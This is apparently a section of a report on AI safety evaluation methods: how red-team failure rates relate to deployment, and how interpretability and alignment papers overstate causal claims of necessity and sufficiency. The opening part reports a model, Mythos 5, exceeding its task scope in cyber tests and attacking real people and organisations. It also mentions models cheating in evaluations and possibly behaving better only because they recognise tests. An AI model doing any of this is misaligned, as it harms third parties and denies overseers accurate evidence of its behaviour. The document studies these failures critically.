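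### How often a failure would occur in use

A found failure does not show how often the model would fail in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another AISI cyber test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was AISI's standard practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

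Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval applies to runs with the same task and settings. To estimate the failure rate in use, someone would also need to know how often users put the model in a similar situation and what the safeguards would do there. If, to use an invented figure, one session in 10,000 created such a situation, and the model behaved as it did in the test, the failure would occur about once in 48,000 sessions. The test does not measure how often such situations arise.

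Red-teamers make the estimate even harder because they look for situations where a model is likely to fail, so the failure rates they find can be far higher than the rate in use. They can also undercount failures. AISI calls its figures for models cheating in evaluations lower-bound estimates because the monitor for cheating may miss some cases.

A developer also can't dismiss all of Mythos 5's attacks on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real and nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real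 people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated could do the same outside a test. But failures in a simulation are not all equally likely to recur in deployment, since a model might sometimes be correct that nothing is at stake.

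XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training might have removed the problem, or the newer models might have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Either would explain the better test results, but only better training would also make the models safer in use.

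## How often published claims go beyond their evidence

Nobody seems to have counted how often safety researchers call something necessary when they have shown only that it is sufficient, or the reverse. Biologists know that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in thousands of papers a year, but they don't know how many misuse it. The closest counts in AI are mostly of causal wording in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Kaur's audit of test suites and Feng and colleagues' criticism of unlearning tests examine the evidence, not the wording of the claims.

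In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had a language model check a description of a circuit separately for evidence of necessity and evidence of sufficiency. They report results only for a toy description of GPT-2's name circuit, which passed both checks. Such a tool could help with the missing count by finding papers that offer no evidence of necessity, but it might miss a badly designed ablation.

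### Three levels of causal claim

The largest of the nearest counts comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. They used Pearl's three levels of causal claim:

- **Association:** A goes along with B. For example, a pattern in the activations predicts whether a model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing A changes B, on average over some set of prompts.
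- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, B would have been different if A had been different.

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. A pattern that predicts refusals may have no effect on them. An average effect also does not show what happened on each prompt, since the same edit can stop some refusals and start others, as it did in OLMo-3.

Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook that assigns a level to each method and to each kind of wording:

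| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a probe, recording which features are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests that no alternative produces the behaviour, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit", "necessary for" |

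A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method. Describing a patching result as "the circuit" gives a gap of one level, because "the" suggests there is no other circuit. Saying that a model "encodes" something because a probe can detect it gives a gap of two levels.

### What the 53.5% measures

Joshi and colleagues took the claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, which they chose to cover the main methods rather than at random. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%) went beyond their evidence, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The average rate was 64% in papers that looked for circuits and 35% in applied papers, though there were only seven applied papers. Claims in abstracts went beyond their evidence at almost the same rate as claims elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain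 the gaps.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding. People defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples the model followed. When the team checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, 16% needed correcting, mostly because the model had recorded the wrong location for a claim.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims separately. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, which fell short of the 0.6 standard the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of the claims.

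These disagreements greatly affect the headline figure, the share of claims with a gap, which ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, which is below the published interval. That interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder. Even if the models had agreed, that would not have proved them right, because they were trained on much of the same text.

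Joshi and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule, which accepts claims whose gap depends entirely on a conventional verb or the word "the". This applies to 12 of the 99 claims and lowers the rate to 47.0%. They classify "encodes" as a counterfactual word in the codebook but as an association word in their checklist for authors, so a probing result described with that word has a gap of two levels under the codebook and no gap under the checklist.

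The researchers warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are "untrustworthy", because it measures how a reader might interpret the wording. In one of their examples, a paper that described itself as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm had gaps under the codebook, although several groups had replicated its findings. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes", but the coder noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims.

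### Whether an ablation can support "necessary"

Under the codebook, a claim of necessity that rests on an ablation always has a one-level gap, no matter how many prompts the researcher tests. Some of the 53.5% therefore comes from this rule and not from mistakes in the papers. The rule probably doesn't account for the largest share, because most of the one-level gaps came from patching results described in phrases such as "the circuit".

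The reason for the rule is that necessity is a counterfactual claim. For an input x₀ and a set of components S, Joshi and colleagues write the claim as

output on x₀ with S set to zero ≠ ordinary output on x₀

They say this requires a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed. Unlike with a patient, an experimenter can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same weights and random numbers, changing only one part. The experimenter still has to choose what to replace that part with, but can directly check whether the part is necessary for that input, so the rule is too strict for claims about necessity for a single input.

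No number of reruns can establish that a part is necessary for refusal across all inputs and routes. If removing the part stops refusal on all of 100 prompts, the rule of three implies that the model could still refuse up to about 3% of similar prompts. The rule sets no limit for other kinds of prompts, where another route to refusal, such as Llama-2's system prompt, may be active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, avoids this problem with narrower wording: "Ablation suggests necessity on a distribution; steering suggests sufficiency in a context."

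A claim of necessity also has to specify what was necessary. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang found a direction from which a probe could read the answer, erased that direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about as accurate as the old one in every case tested, because the same information was present elsewhere in the activations. On the bracket task, erasing the direction still reduced one model's accuracy by nearly a third. The direction was therefore necessary for some of that model's correct answers, but the experiment could not show whether the information was necessary, because the information was still present after the erasure.

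To test that, Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two larger, pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, but lost less than 3% when Jiang removed equal numbers of random directions instead. Information might still have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The codebook also can't show how often researchers confuse necessary and sufficient conditions. It gives the same one-level gap to a claim that a part is necessary whether researchers ablated the part or only steered with it. If they call a part sufficient after only ablating it, the claim gets no gap, because both the method and the wording are at the level of intervention. Counting these mistakes would require coding the 186 claims again.

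### When sufficiency and necessity come apart

Loose wording would matter less if parts that were sufficient for a behaviour were usually also necessary for it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured sufficiency and necessity for several features said to control a behaviour. One behaviour was declining to answer a question about an unfamiliar film, song, city or athlete.

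They paired questions about unfamiliar things with questions about familiar ones. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from the unfamiliar question into the run on the familiar one. To measure how much the model depended on the feature, they copied the value the other way. They divided each change by the natural difference D between the two kinds of question:

sufficiency = (rise in declining on familiar questions) / D

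dependence = (fall in declining on unfamiliar questions) / D

In some cases they also measured dependence by disrupting an earlier part of the model, restoring the feature, and seeing how much of the behaviour came back. They reported the larger of the two results.

| Feature | Sufficiency | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for unfamiliar things, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unfamiliar things, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
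| Previously published feature for unfamiliar things, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | at least 0.07 |
| 147 features for matching verbs to subjects, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Inferring necessity from the high sufficiency figure would have been badly wrong in Llama, and inferring sufficiency from dependence would have been wrong in Gemma. Only the grammar features, in a very small model, did well on both necessity and sufficiency.

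Steering with the published feature can mislead because the published strength is higher than the model ever reaches by itself. At that strength, the feature was sufficient to raise the rate of declining from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the token that ends the name, the rate rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

This handful of features is not a survey, and each test on the two directions changed a single token. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the true dependence could be higher.

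Researchers may also end up with more evidence of sufficiency than of necessity for a practical reason. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features that make up a model's assistant persona, used steering because ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that feature was known to be tied to. The paper concludes that ablation understates a feature's role. That may be true, since models often have backup mechanisms, but the same result would be expected if the feature was not necessary. If other researchers drop ablation for the same reason, evidence against necessity will rarely be published.

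### Assumptions that papers leave out

Every causal conclusion depends on assumptions that the experiment does not test. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a pathway that is normally inactive, but Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, counted how many papers state such assumptions.

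In one review of ten interpretability papers, none had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed some of them elsewhere. Five papers treated a performance measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The two that kept the performance measure separate from the causal claim were both about how such tests can fail.

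Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so they don't offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. Some of the coding also seems harsh. For Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2, Lin and Liu list the circuit's completeness as an assumption and record no test that could have refuted the claims. But although their paper had no section headed "assumptions", Wang and colleagues did test the circuit for completeness, and reported that a deliberate search found large failures.

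Two coders assessed a further 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no section on assumptions, but this adds little evidence because an abstract would rarely mention one. The coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26, which implies that they would have agreed in about 42% of cases by chance alone. The number of papers coded as substituting a performance measure was 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. Lin and Liu accept that these numbers depend on the coding rule.

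In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether models that were given a hint naming a wrong option in a multiple-choice question drew on that hint when explaining their answers. In one model, changing a direction that tracked the hint had a clearly larger effect on the explanation than changing a random direction. Many researchers would accept this as proof that the explanation drew on the hint. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The comparison with a random direction had relied on the unstated assumption that the fitting procedure itself contributed nothing.

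### Alignment papers and safety cases

Outside interpretability, the counts are smaller still. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several principles, including matching the strength of claims to the evidence. All four groups of papers averaged exactly 1 on that principle, meaning partial compliance. The averages may be identical partly because coders had to prefer a 1 to a 2 when in doubt. Navaie coded most of the papers alone, and two of the groups contained a single paper.

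In a separate pilot on ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. This is partly expected, since a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations.

Safety cases can also claim more than their evidence supports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers judged this conclusion "materially broader" than the argument made for it. The conclusion was about an unspecified "model X" in an unspecified "deployment Y", while the evidence came from particular versions of a model in a loosely defined internal setting. This single case doesn't show how often safety cases have this problem, but a decision to release a model could rest on a document of this kind.

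### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers object to the focus on causal wording. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should be judged by results on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, if steering makes a model safer on a task that resembles the real problem, it is useful, whether or not the steering direction is the mechanism the model normally uses. Lin and Liu discuss a similar objection, that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that their proposal applies only to papers that use causal language, and that engineers can just describe what they did.

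Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a practical task is informative only if it will carry over to other conditions. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that researchers can't predict such failures without knowing which explanations of the model's internal workings the evidence has ruled out.

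The pragmatists are right about some uses, such as an emergency switch that forces refusals, which a developer can test under the conditions it will operate in. Their argument is much weaker for claims that a model can't do something, or that an attacker can't get round a protection, because those claims cover conditions that nobody has tested. A causal account would help there, but so would testing on a wider range of inputs and attacks, and Joshi and colleagues themselves say that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Both sides could accept claims limited to the conditions tested.

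### Proposed reporting practices

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, list every safety claim, its scope and the material needed to check it. Some evidence for claims about the most capable models may be too dangerous to publish, but reviewers could examine sensitive material in confidence. If confidential review is impossible, authors would have to make a weaker claim.

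Joshi and colleagues propose a checklist for interpretability papers. Authors write down the exact quantity they measured, the level of evidence their method provides and the level their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher level than the method provides, they run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the variations they tried (such as different prompts or kinds of ablation), and the models and tasks the result applies to.

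Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that justifies the causal conclusion.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
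5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Neither proposal includes an explicit question about whether a claim concerns necessity or sufficiency. An author who ablated a part and called it sufficient would pass Joshi and colleagues' comparison of levels. Adding that question, as Lan and colleagues do in their tool, would take one more line.

The refusal direction shows how Lin and Liu's fourth step would help authors. Calling the direction necessary for refusal assumes that nothing else in the prompt can make the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues' runs with a system prompt showed that this is false for Llama-2. If a paper reported that result next to the word "necessary", readers would know which models the claim covers.
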